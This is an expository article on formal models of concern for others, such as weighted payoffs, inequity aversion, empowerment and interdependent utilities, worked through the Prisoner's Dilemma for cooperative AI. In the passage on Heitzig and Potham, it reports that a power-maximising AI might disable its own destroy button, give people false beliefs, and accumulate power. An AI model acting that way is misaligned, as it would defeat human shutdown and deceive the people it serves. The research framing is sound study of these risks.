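# Formal models of concern for others and mutual recognition as a basis for cooperative AI

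## What it means to build concern for others into an agent

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Most formal models give each agent a goal that concerns only itself. To describe people more faithfully, economists and philosophers also built models in which one agent's goal depends on how another agent fares, and AI researchers have since borrowed them. Two agents can also care about each other, notice that they do, and perhaps change as a result. Anyone who specifies such an agent has to decide what it values about the other agent, how much, and whether that depends on who the other agent is.

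Much of the practical interest comes from cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, to improve their joint welfare. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car that needs to cross several busy lanes depends on another car to make room, and the other car may do so only if it can count on the first to keep moving. Driving has mixed motives, because the two cars' interests partly agree and partly conflict, unlike chess and go, where AI had its famous successes and whatever one player wins the other loses.

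Dafoe and colleagues mainly sought to improve understanding, communication, commitments and institutions. They wrote that their field "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given". Building concern into an agent changes those preferences, so it sits on the border between cooperative AI and alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Motive is also not the only thing AI agents lack. In the experiments of *CooperBench* (2026), agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. An agent that cares about its partner will still be a poor teammate if it cannot work out what the partner is doing.

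### The Prisoner's Dilemma

One small game is enough to try out most of these models. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are *material payoffs*, written π, which are what an agent gets from an outcome (money, points, years of freedom) before concern for others is added. Steven Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), gives the four payoffs their usual names: the temptation T (here 5), the reward R (3), the punishment P (1) and the sucker's payoff S (0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

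Suppose each player cares only about its own payoff. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, defecting is Row's *best response*, the choice that gives it the highest payoff given what the other player does. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating. Column faces the same payoffs, so both players defect and get 1.

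That outcome is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes in the table that is not. Steady cooperation also beats taking turns at defecting, which averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A situation like this, where each agent does better by not cooperating but all do worse if none cooperates, is a *social dilemma*.

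In the table, if Column cooperates, Row's cooperation lowers Row's payoff by 2 and raises Column's by 3. If Column defects, Row's cooperation lowers Row's payoff by 1 and raises Column's by 4. Column gains more than Row loses in both cases, but a selfish Row ignores Column's gain.

Letting the players talk first does not get them to cooperate. Don Ross, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, calls their promises "cheap talk" because nothing enforces them. Letting Column move second, after seeing Row's choice, does not help either. Column would defect in both cases, taking 5 over 3 if Row cooperated and 1 over 0 if Row defected. Row foresees this and defects.

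Repetition does help. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. According to Kuhn, the mathematician John Nash sent them comments describing a strategy now known as GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. When the game has no fixed end, two GRIM players can be in equilibrium. With the payoffs above, this requires at least a one-half chance that each round leads to another. At exactly one half, a player expects two rounds, so steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3 = 6, while defecting at once brings 5 now and an expected 1 later, also 6. If the chance is higher, cooperating is worth more.

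Neither GRIM player cares about the other. Each cooperates because doing so benefits itself later, which is called *instrumental cooperation*. Cooperation alone is therefore weak evidence of concern.

### From payoff to utility

An agent's choices can be described as maximising its *utility*, written u, which includes any concern it has for others. For a selfish agent, utility is the same as material payoff. The two differ when the agent has an *other-regarding preference*, a preference that depends on what happens to another agent, such as altruism or spite. Purely selfish preferences may not be the norm among people. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (Istrate, 2021) cites an experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues on contributions to a shared pot, in which only 30 to 40 per cent of people had purely selfish preferences.

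The simplest way to write concern down is a weighted average:

u = (1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · other's payoff

An agent with *concern weight* λ gives weight λ to the other agent's payoff and 1 − λ to its own. If λ is one half in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's utility is 3 when both cooperate, 2.5 when exactly one does, and 1 when both defect. Cooperating then gives Row higher utility whatever Column does, so two such agents cooperate.

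Ross would say that players who care about each other haven't solved the Prisoner's Dilemma. A utility function covers everything a player cares about, so they are playing a different game, and a solution that quietly alters the payoffs is "a disguised way of changing the subject". This seems right as a warning to people who model behaviour they can only observe, but deciding what an agent maximises is part of the job of building one.

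In another of Ross's examples, which matters more to someone building an agent, Mother Teresa wants to feed the children of Calcutta, and an equally selfless Mother Juanita wants to feed the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and least if each nominates her own. The two women are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gives great weight to other people but none to what the other player wants, and players get out of the dilemma by giving weight to what the other player wants.

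The weighted average also implicitly assumes that both agents' utilities are measured in the same unit. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Decision Theory* (2015), their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that a utility scale built from one agent's choices has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, so one agent's 3 can't be equated with another's without further assumptions. Multiplying Column's utilities by ten doesn't change Column's choices, but it makes a λ of one half act like a λ of ten elevenths. Payoffs in a common currency avoid this problem, but it returns when one agent values the other's utility.

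In machine learning the goal usually takes the form of a *reward*. In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase its total reward over time. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning* several agents learn this way at once, each from its own reward. If two simple learners receive their own payoffs from the table as rewards and have no memory of earlier rounds, each earns 1 or 2 points more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both drift towards defection. A designer can build in concern by adding a share of the other's payoff to each learner's reward.

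Dafoe and colleagues list "utility function" and "reward function" among several names for an agent's preferences. For a trained agent, reward is the signal that shapes it during training, and utility describes the choices it makes afterwards. Distinguishing the two is useful because training can produce an agent whose choices do not match the reward its designer wrote.

### Four meanings of mutual recognition

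*Mutual recognition* means, roughly, that each agent treats the other as mattering and responds to being treated that way. People have tried to formalise this in four quite different ways.

**Each agent values the other's state.** Row's utility includes how Column fares, and Column's includes how Row fares, so two concern weights are enough to model this. Row need not know that Column cares back, and could have the same preferences about a creature that cannot notice Row's concern. Mattias Iser describes a similar split among philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* entry. Some hold that one can recognise animals or even inanimate nature, while others limit recognition to beings that can recognise in return.

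**Each responds to the other's character or intentions.** Row's behaviour depends on Column's *type*, the lasting character behind Column's actions. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes agents that infer a partner's intentions from present signals and the trust built up in past play. This can improve their cooperation and reduce misunderstandings caused by noise and mistakes. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) reviews work on programs that can read each other's source code before they move. Such a program could, for instance, cooperate only with exact copies of itself, without having any concern for them.

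**Each player reasons as part of a pair.** Row asks what the two should do, and then does its part. In one version that Istrate discusses, an agent scores each action by the payoff it would get if everyone chose that action. Cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 1, so both players cooperate, although neither gives any weight to the other's payoff. The social theorist Jon Elster, whom Istrate cites, objected that this is close to magical thinking, since Row's choice does not cause Column's.

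**Each can be changed by the other.** One agent's conduct can change the other's concern weight, or its whole policy. Column's kindness today might raise Row's λ tomorrow. This goes further than responding to character. A GRIM player reacts strongly to a defection but follows the same rule throughout, whereas an agent that can be changed may end the encounter with a different rule.

The philosophical source for this work is G. W. F. Hegel, who held, according to Honneth's *Recognition* (1998), that human self-consciousness depends on recognition. Johann Gottlieb Fichte had already argued that people grasp their own freedom only when another free being "summons" them by word or deed. In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), this meeting becomes a fight in which each side risks its life to prove that it is more than an animal. One side gives in and becomes a slave, but the master gains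 no real recognition, because he does not regard the slave as someone whose recognition counts. On Iser's account, only institutions that secure recognition in both directions resolve this. Scholars disagree about what such recognition requires. Terry Pinkard, Robert Brandom and Molly Farneth take it to be mutual authority, in which each may hold the other to account. Alexandre Kojève stressed the wish to count as something above mere biological life. Stern (2021), in *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?*, rejects the authority reading. He relies on a later passage in which a wrongdoer confesses and the judge, after long resistance, stops claiming the right to judge, and he concludes that recognition means seeing the other as a complete individual. Given this disagreement, no formal model can be called the Hegelian one. Still, the story of the master implies that how much Column's regard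 is worth to Row should depend on Row's regard for Column, a requirement that a plain concern weight cannot meet.

### Two questions for any such model

Checking whether the model produces cooperation is mostly a matter of calculation. We replace the payoffs in the table with the agents' utilities, or change their rule of reasoning, and see which outcomes are then stable. It is harder to tell whether the model predicts anything that an ordinary utility function over outcomes would not. A model that does not is a *restatement* of an old utility function in terms of concern for others.

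The worry arises because utility functions are so easy to construct. Steele and Stefánsson state the basic theorem that if an agent can rank every pair of options in a finite set, and its rankings never run in a circle, then some utility function represents its preferences. Numbering the options from worst to best, with the same number for ties, gives such a function.

The theorem does not mention motives. Suppose Row cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row may have a concern weight of one half, or may have no interest in Column but dislike defecting enough to take 2.5 off any payoff it brings. In the second case, defecting is worth 2.5 against a cooperator, less than the 3 from cooperating, and −1.5 against a defector, less than the 0 from cooperating. Row cooperates in both cases, so nobody watching this one game could tell which motive Row has.

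Many economists are untroubled by this. Ross explains that since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, they have treated "agents maximise their utility" as true by definition, which lets the same mathematics cover people, bees and firms. But this means that a utility function that fits an agent's choices well reveals little about what goes on inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record a related doubt that the beliefs and desires theorists derive from an agent's choices need not be the ones it actually has.

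A utility function can also represent an agent that responds to intentions, provided the outcomes are described in enough detail. Suppose Row cooperates with a friendly partner and defects against a hostile one, even when the material payoffs are identical. No function of those payoffs alone can represent this behaviour, but a modeller can always treat "3 points each with a friend" and "3 points each with an enemy" as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome defends a move of this kind, arguing that if the context changes how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include the context. This is reasonable case by case, but without a limit on such redescription, no behaviour could count against the model.

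So a model of concern has content only if it rules out some choices. Dean's lecture slides, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, make the general point that a model with unobservable parts can be tested through the conditions it places on observable choices. Keeping λ at one half across games rules out many choices, far more than allowing a new λ for each game does. The tests for restatement build on that difference.

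Although restating an agent's utilities in terms of concern for others does not explain why agents cooperate, it can still be useful to an engineer. Istrate grants that a modeller could include concern for others in an agent's utilities, but adds that keeping it explicit may matter for implementation. Designers can inspect an explicit weight, adjust it and reuse it in a new task, whereas they would have to rewrite a bare list of utilities for every game.

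## Choosing what about the other the agent values

Once concern for another agent has an explicit weight, a designer has to decide what the weight applies to. Options include the other's payoff, the gap between the two agents' payoffs, and the range of things the other can do. The choice affects more than how kindly the agent behaves, because each option turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game.

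### Weighting the other's payoff

The simplest option is the weighted average, with λ on the other's payoff and 1 − λ on the agent's own, which economists have used on and off for years as a model of plain altruism. It gives Row these utilities:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 5λ |
| **Row defects** | 5 − 5λ | 1 |

If Column defects, Row gets 5λ by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is a best response once λ reaches 0.2. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5λ by defecting, so cooperating is a best response only once λ reaches 0.4. Cooperating with a defector requires less concern because Row gives up less and Column gains more.

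When λ is below 0.2, both players still defect. Between 0.2 and 0.4, Row does best by cooperating if Column defects and defecting if Column cooperates. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In two of the game's equilibria, one player cooperates and gets nothing while the other defects and gets 5, and the players have no basis in the game for choosing between these. In another equilibrium, both players randomise, cooperating with probability 5λ − 1. At λ = 0.3, each cooperates half the time and earns 2.25 points on average, which is more than they would get from mutual defection but less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

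Above 0.4, cooperating is dominant, so two such players cooperate without having to trust each other or even know that the other cares. But a selfish Column can defect against such a Row every time and collect 5.

Many papers write the same preference as own payoff + w · other's payoff. The two forms agree when w = λ/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.4 is the same as w = 2/3, and λ = 0.2 is the same as w = 1/4. If a designer confuses the two weights and sets w to 0.4 to meet the λ threshold, the agent's λ is only about 0.29, and two such agents play Chicken.

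These results also assume that the agent puts weight on the other's payoff. If the agent instead put weight on the other's utility, which may itself depend on the agent's utility, a modeller would have to solve for both utilities together.

### Disliking unequal payoffs

A positive weight on the other's payoff can't explain why people sometimes give up money to make someone else worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who wanted more money for themselves, or for both players, would accept any positive offer. But in experiments, responders often reject low offers, and most proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum.

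Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explained this by supposing that some people dislike unequal outcomes, a preference known as *inequity aversion*. With two players, their utility function is:

u = own payoff − α · (how far the agent is behind) − β · (how far the agent is ahead)

At most one of the two gaps is above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β, since people mind being behind more than being ahead. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. A player who is behind and has α = 4 would pay a dollar to cost the other $1.25. AI researchers have since added the same two terms to the rewards of learning agents.

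In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get the same payoff under mutual cooperation and under mutual defection, so their utilities stay at 3 and 1. A player that defects against a cooperator is 5 points ahead and gets 5 − 5β. Cooperating is therefore a best response to a cooperator when β is at least 0.4, the same threshold as for λ. A player that cooperates with a defector is 5 points behind and gets −5α. This is never more than the 1 it would get by defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium for every α.

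Two players with β above 0.4 thus each want to cooperate if the other will and defect if the other won't, so cooperation depends on trust. Each must believe that the other will cooperate with a probability of at least (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1). For α = 1 and β = 0.6, this threshold is 6/7. For α = 4 and the same β, it rises to 21/22, because a player with a higher α loses more by ending up behind.

Mutual cooperation requires both players to dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt show for a family of Prisoner's Dilemmas that if only one player dislikes it strongly enough, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Their rough calibration, based on the offers people make in ultimatum games, puts about 40 per cent of people above β = 0.5, where β measures how strongly a person dislikes being ahead. The chance that two people drawn at random are both in that group is then only 16 per cent. A player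 who needs to be six-sevenths sure that a partner will cooperate therefore can't rely on a random draw.

Letting the players move in turn makes a large difference. Suppose Row is selfish and moves first, and Column has β above 0.4. Column answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so Row cooperates, because that gets 3 and defecting gets 1. A Column with λ = 0.5 would cooperate either way, so the same Row would defect and get 5. The more generous preference therefore leads a selfish partner to defect. Fehr and Schmidt cite two sets of experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who moved simultaneously.

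The dislike of being behind makes trust harder, but it can support cooperation once players can punish. Suppose that after the round a player can remove 3 points from the other for every point it gives up. Row has α = 1 and has cooperated with a defector, so it has 0 points to Column's 5 and a utility of −5. By giving up 2.5 points, Row takes 7.5 from Column, which leaves both at −2.5 and raises Row's utility to −2.5. Row's threat to punish is therefore credible, and a selfish Column that expects punishment will cooperate. If Row also has β above 0.4, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though only Row cares about fairness, but so is mutual defection. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter that the paper discusses, people in groups of four chose how much to contribute to a shared pot. By the last round, most contributed close to nothing when they could not punish, while about 80 per cent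 of the same people contributed everything when they could.

### Combining fairness with total gain

The ultimatum game does not clearly show that people dislike being behind, because rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer as well as making the outcome more equal. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) reports 29 small games, with 467 participants, that separate such motives. When nobody had proposed the split, none of 36 participants refused one that gave the other person 800 and themselves 200. In another game, about half the participants chose 750 for the other person and 375 for themselves over 400 each. They gave up 25 for an outcome that left them behind, which no one with the Fehr–Schmidt utility function would do.

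Charness and Rabin let the weight on the other's payoff depend on who is ahead. The weight is ρ (rho) when the agent has more than the other and σ (sigma) when the agent has less, and the agent's own payoff gets the remaining weight. A reciprocity term lowers both ρ and σ if the other has behaved badly. Setting ρ = σ = λ gives the plain weighted average, and setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives the Fehr–Schmidt function. Charness and Rabin favour positive values for both, with ρ larger than σ.

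Separating the weights also explains where the two thresholds for λ come from. An agent that defects against a cooperator is ahead, so ρ decides whether it will, and the threshold is 0.4. An agent that cooperates with a defector is behind, so σ decides, and the threshold is 0.2. If both players have the same weights, there are four possible games:

| | σ below 0.2 | σ above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **ρ below 0.4** | Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect | Chicken: one cooperates and the other defects, or both randomise |
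| **ρ above 0.4** | Problem of trust: both cooperate or both defect | Cooperation is dominant |

Charness and Rabin's estimates show that using one weight or two can change which game the agents face. When they fitted a single weight on the other's payoff to their participants' choices, it came out at 0.212, which would make the Prisoner's Dilemma a game of Chicken. When they fitted separate weights for being ahead (ρ) and behind (σ), and allowed for reciprocity, ρ was 0.424 and σ was 0.023, which would make it a problem of trust. The second version fits the choices far better, so a designer who used the single weight would be modelling the wrong game. These estimates are averages over people who differ a good deal, and 0.424 is only just above the threshold for a problem of trust, so they can't settle how any particular pair would play.

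A much larger comparison also favours keeping the motives apart. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested 476 utility functions on people's predictions of how others would divide payoffs. The best one had separate terms for altruism, envy at being behind and guilt at being ahead, and altruism was largely independent of the other two. Their participants, unpaid undergraduates, on average weighted their own payoff about three times as heavily as the other person's. If we ignore the other terms, that corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.25, again in the range for Chicken. About 27 per cent gave the other's payoff a negative weight.

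Charness and Rabin also propose a utility function that builds fairness in without any wish to pull others down. Writing k for how much the agent cares about the general good and δ for how much of that care goes to whoever has least, it is:

u = (1 − k) · own payoff + k · [δ · smallest payoff + (1 − δ) · total payoff]

With δ = 0 this reduces to own payoff + k · other's payoff, and cooperating becomes a best response at the earlier thresholds, k = 1/4 against a defector and k = 2/3 against a cooperator. In general, these thresholds are 1/(4(1 − δ)) and 2/(3 + 2δ). As δ rises, the agent becomes more willing to cooperate with a cooperator and less willing to cooperate with a defector, because cooperating with a defector leaves one player with nothing. Both thresholds equal 1/2 at δ = 1/2. For smaller δ, values of k between the thresholds produce Chicken, and for larger δ they produce a problem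 of trust. Above δ = 3/4, no amount of care makes cooperating with a defector worthwhile. A designer can choose between unconditional and conditional cooperation by adjusting δ, and the agent never gains from another's loss as such.

### Valuing the other's options

All these functions take the other's payoff as an input. But an assistant often doesn't know what the person it helps wants, and the person may not be able to say. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposed helping another agent by giving it more choice. It relied on theoretical work by Turner and colleagues showing that, under certain symmetries, most goals are easier to pursue from a position with more options.

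Franzmeyer and colleagues measured choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the other agent can reach within n steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of its state after n steps, −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of each state, which is highest when many states are about equally likely. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of its next action, which takes much less computation. The helper learns to maximise the discounted sum of the other's choice over time. Because the state of the world includes the helper's own position, a helper maximising plain entropic choice could score well by wandering about. They removed this incentive by calculating the entropy with the helper's actions held fixed.

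In a grid world, the helper learned to stand on a switch that kept a door open, so the other agent could reach an apple behind it. In a foraging game that needed two agents, the helper did about as well as one trained on the other agent's actual reward. In a game of tag, helpers protected the other agent from its pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward did, perhaps because the other agent's choice gives a learning signal at every step, while being caught is rare.

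The method can also backfire. In one layout, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, where there are few places to go. With a short look-ahead and a high weight on later steps, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the other agent out. This preserved the agent's options but kept it from the apple, the one thing it wanted. A longer look-ahead fixed this case, but the underlying fault is that the method treats all states as equally worth reaching. Another weakness is that immediate choice gives a score of zero to an agent that heads straight for its goal with no doubt about its next step.

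In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Row player that values only the number of outcomes Column can reach is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Column can reach two outcomes either way, although they are worth 3 and 5 to Column if Row cooperates and only 0 and 1 if Row defects.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of states. They propose that an AI system should maximise human power, in the sense of people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, and a person's power, in bits, is:

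power = log₂ Σ (probability of attaining goal g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and the system does not try to guess which one is theirs. Setting the exponent ζ (zeta) above 1 favors reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which puts four goals within reach, each with probability 1/2, is worth 0 bits.

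In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depends on the list of goals. If each of the four outcomes is a separate goal, Column has 1 bit of power whatever Row does, and Row is indifferent again. Column's possible goals could instead be to get at least 0, at least 1, at least 3 and at least 5 points. If Row cooperates, Column can attain all four by defecting, which is 2 bits. If Row defects, Column can attain only the first two, which is 1 bit. Row now cooperates, but only because the designer has reintroduced Column's payoffs by defining the goals in terms of them.

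A system built this way has no payoff of its own, but a player like Row does, so a designer would also have to decide how many points each bit is worth.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated human and its goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. They also worked out some less desirable consequences of the idea. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would reduce what they could achieve. It would generally disable a button that destroys it, because it could no longer help once destroyed, and it might come to hold more power than the people it serves.

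Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The assistant maximised the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly a person's actions determine what happens next. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, this left the bystander with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random. The range was 49 to 96 per cent for an assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps.

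Caring about the user's options was therefore no worse for the bystander than caring about the user's goals, and sometimes much better. The problem in both cases was that the assistant gave the bystander no weight. In further trials, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward.

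### What each choice requires

To use weighted payoffs or inequity aversion, an agent needs the other's payoffs in a form it can compare with its own. Fehr and Schmidt could take this for granted because the participants in the experiments played for money and knew how everyone's earnings were determined. An AI system that helps people usually has no such figures. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019) conclude in *Empathic Autonomous Agents* that, because each agent's utility scale is arbitrary, agents that weigh one another's utilities need a shared system of values.

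In their example, vehicles A and B meet at a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. If B goes first, A waits 10 units of time. If A goes first, B waits 20, because A is slower. The shared system assigns 1 to not waiting and 0 to waiting forever, and subtracts 0.1 for every 10 units of waiting. The agents multiply their utilities and choose the order with the higher product. The product is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if B goes first and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 if A goes first, so A waits. Doubling all of A's utilities would double both products, so the choice doesn't depend on the units. It does depend on where zero is set. Subtracting 0.85 from all of A's utilities would leave A's preferences unchanged, but the products would become 0.05 and 0.12, and B would have to wait.

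The weighted average, by contrast, requires a common unit but not a common zero point. Adding 2 points to each of Column's payoffs changes nothing for a Row with a fixed λ, because Row's choice still makes the same difference to Column. Multiplying Column's payoffs by ten, however, lowers the λ at which Row cooperates with a cooperator from 0.4 to about 0.06.

Inequity aversion depends on who has more, so both players' payoffs must be measured in the same unit and from the same zero. If Row has α = β = 0.5, it cooperates with a cooperator because cooperating gives it a utility of 3 and defecting gives it 2.5. Adding 2 points to all of Column's payoffs puts Row behind under mutual cooperation, which lowers Row's utility there to 2 and raises its utility from defecting to 3.5. Row now defects, although neither player's own incentives have changed. Any rule that favours whoever has least also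 needs a common unit and zero.

Measures of power avoid arbitrary scales, because the probability of attaining a goal always lies between 0 and 1. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count this as an advantage over utilities, because one person with enormous utilities can outweigh everybody else. They also derive the logarithmic formula from explicit requirements, such as that power over two unconnected parts of life should add up. But the choice of goals can now affect the result, as the choice of scale did for utilities. Adding "at least 2" and "at least 4" to Column's goals raises the value of Row's cooperation from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits, although the game is the same.

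Methods that don't use a person's actual goals can still need a model of the person. Franzmeyer and colleagues' method estimates where the other agent is likely to go, and in the foraging and tag games they calculated the helper's reward directly from the other agent's policy. Heitzig and Potham's method requires a model of how people would act for each goal they might have, including the mistakes they would make. If that model overestimates what people can do with an option, the system will provide options they can't use and count them as power.

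## Solving models in which each agent values the other's utility

An agent can also put its weight on the other's utility, so that it wants whatever the other wants. This would help the two selfless women in Ross's example, who each cared about children in a different city but not about what the other was trying to do. But if Row's utility depends on Column's and Column's depends on Row's, neither can be calculated first. Theodore Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) presents this as a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. If Juliet enjoys her dinner, Romeo is happier, which makes Juliet happier, which makes Romeo happier again.

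Economists call equations of this kind *interdependent utilities*. Solving them means finding, for each outcome, a set of utilities that satisfies all the equations at once. The result is an ordinary game, called the *reduced form*, in which utilities depend only on actions.

### Two agents

Let Row put weight a on Column's utility, and Column put weight b on Row's:

u₁ = π₁ + a·u₂

u₂ = π₂ + b·u₁

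Replacing u₂ in the first equation with the right-hand side of the second gives:

u₁ = π₁ + a·π₂ + ab·u₁

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − ab)·u₁ = π₁ + a·π₂, and therefore:

u₁ = (π₁ + a·π₂) / (1 − ab)

As long as ab is below 1, dividing by 1 − ab scales all of Row's utilities by the same positive factor, so its ranking of outcomes stays the same. Row chooses exactly as it would with a fixed weight a on Column's payoff, or a concern weight λ of a/(1 + a). Column's concern for Row affects only the size of the scaling factor.

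With a = b = 0.5, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 3⅓, 6⅔ |
| **Row defects** | 6⅔, 3⅓ | 2, 2 |

This is Chicken, the same game that a fixed λ of one third produces. So when two agents have linear concern for each other's utility, the model is equivalent to plain altruism.

A slightly different way of writing the loop seems to contradict this. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, let each person's utility be a weighted average of their own payoff and the other's utility. If Row and Column put weights λ₁ and λ₂ on each other's utility, Row's weight on Column's payoff in the reduced form is:

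λ₁(1 − λ₂) / (1 − λ₁λ₂)

The rest of Row's weight goes to its own payoff. Column's concern for Row now affects how much weight Row puts on Column's payoff. If λ₁ is one half and Column is selfish, that weight is also one half, and Row cooperates whatever Column does. If Column is just like Row, the weight drops to one third and the game is Chicken. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, found the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, where an altruist had more reason to cooperate with an egoist than with another altruist. He explained that defection hurts an egoist more, because an altruist takes some comfort in the defector's gain.

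The two versions give different results because they measure Column's utility in different units. In the first, an extra point for Column adds 1 to Column's utility before any feedback, however much Column cares about Row. In the second, it adds only 1 − λ₂, so the same weight on Column's utility gives less weight to Column's points. Both versions are valid, but a designer can't reuse a weight from one in the other. Two identical agents need a λ of at least two thirds on each other's utility before cooperating becomes a best response to a cooperator, whereas 0.4 is enough when λ applies to payoffs.

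Simon and colleagues show that two agents who value each other's utility can still want different things, even if both are strong altruists. In their model, the agents' utilities are equal only where their payoffs are equal, so the agents can rank a pair of outcomes in opposite ways. The exception is when both put all their weight on the other's utility. The equations then reduce to u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁, which any pair of equal numbers satisfies, so neither agent has a reason to choose one outcome over another.

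### An argument over whether the loop matters

Guy Srinivasan worked through the first version of the loop in *Taking into account another's preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He was puzzled that b had dropped out, since he felt that how much you care about me ought to affect what I do. Richard Kennaway suggested removing the feedback and letting each person value only what the other wants for themselves. Another commenter then showed that the two models are equivalent. Repeatedly substituting the equations into each other multiplies π₁ + a·π₂ by 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − ab) when a and b are positive and ab is below 1. The commenter considered Kennaway's version more general because its weights can be as large as one likes.

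A defender of the loop objected that the models differ once a and b can change, for instance when two people are sometimes together and sometimes apart. The defender argued that people enjoy their happiness more when they share it, and that only the loop captures this. The reply was that the objection compares the two models at different settings.

While the weights stay fixed, no choice can distinguish an agent that values the other's utility from one that puts a fixed weight on the other's payoff. But suppose Row can pick its partner, puts a weight of a = 0.5 on any partner's utility, and expects 3 points each with any of them. Its utility is 4.5 with a partner that puts no weight on Row's utility (b = 0) and 6 with a partner whose weight is b = 0.5. If Row uses this utility to choose between partners, it will give up some points to be with the second one, or to make the first one care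 more. If the payoffs are negative, the feedback between the two utilities magnifies the loss, and Row prefers a partner that is indifferent to it. An agent built with a fixed weight on payoffs has no incentive to choose partners by how much they care about it, or to change how much they care.

One commenter on the thread suspected that people care about each other's happiness and perhaps can't care about each other's utility functions as such. AI systems could be built to care about each other's utility functions, and their utilities might then really grow without limit, which the commenter saw as a practical reason not to build them that way.

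### Three or more agents

Suppose A puts weight 0.5 on B's utility, B puts weight 0.5 on C's, and C cares only about itself. C's utility is just its payoff, so B's utility is π_B + 0.5·π_C, and A's is:

u_A = π_A + 0.5·π_B + 0.25·π_C

A now has a weight of 0.25 on the payoff of C, an agent it may never have met. If B stops caring about C, that weight falls to zero, although A has not changed. A modeller could match either situation with fixed weights on payoffs, but would have to choose new weights for each one.

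In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) use a similar chain to warn against reading too much into the reduced form. In their example, one person cares about a friend, and the friend and a third person care about each other. In the reduced form, the first person appears to work out how the third person's actions will affect them through the friend, even though the first person may not know that the third person exists.

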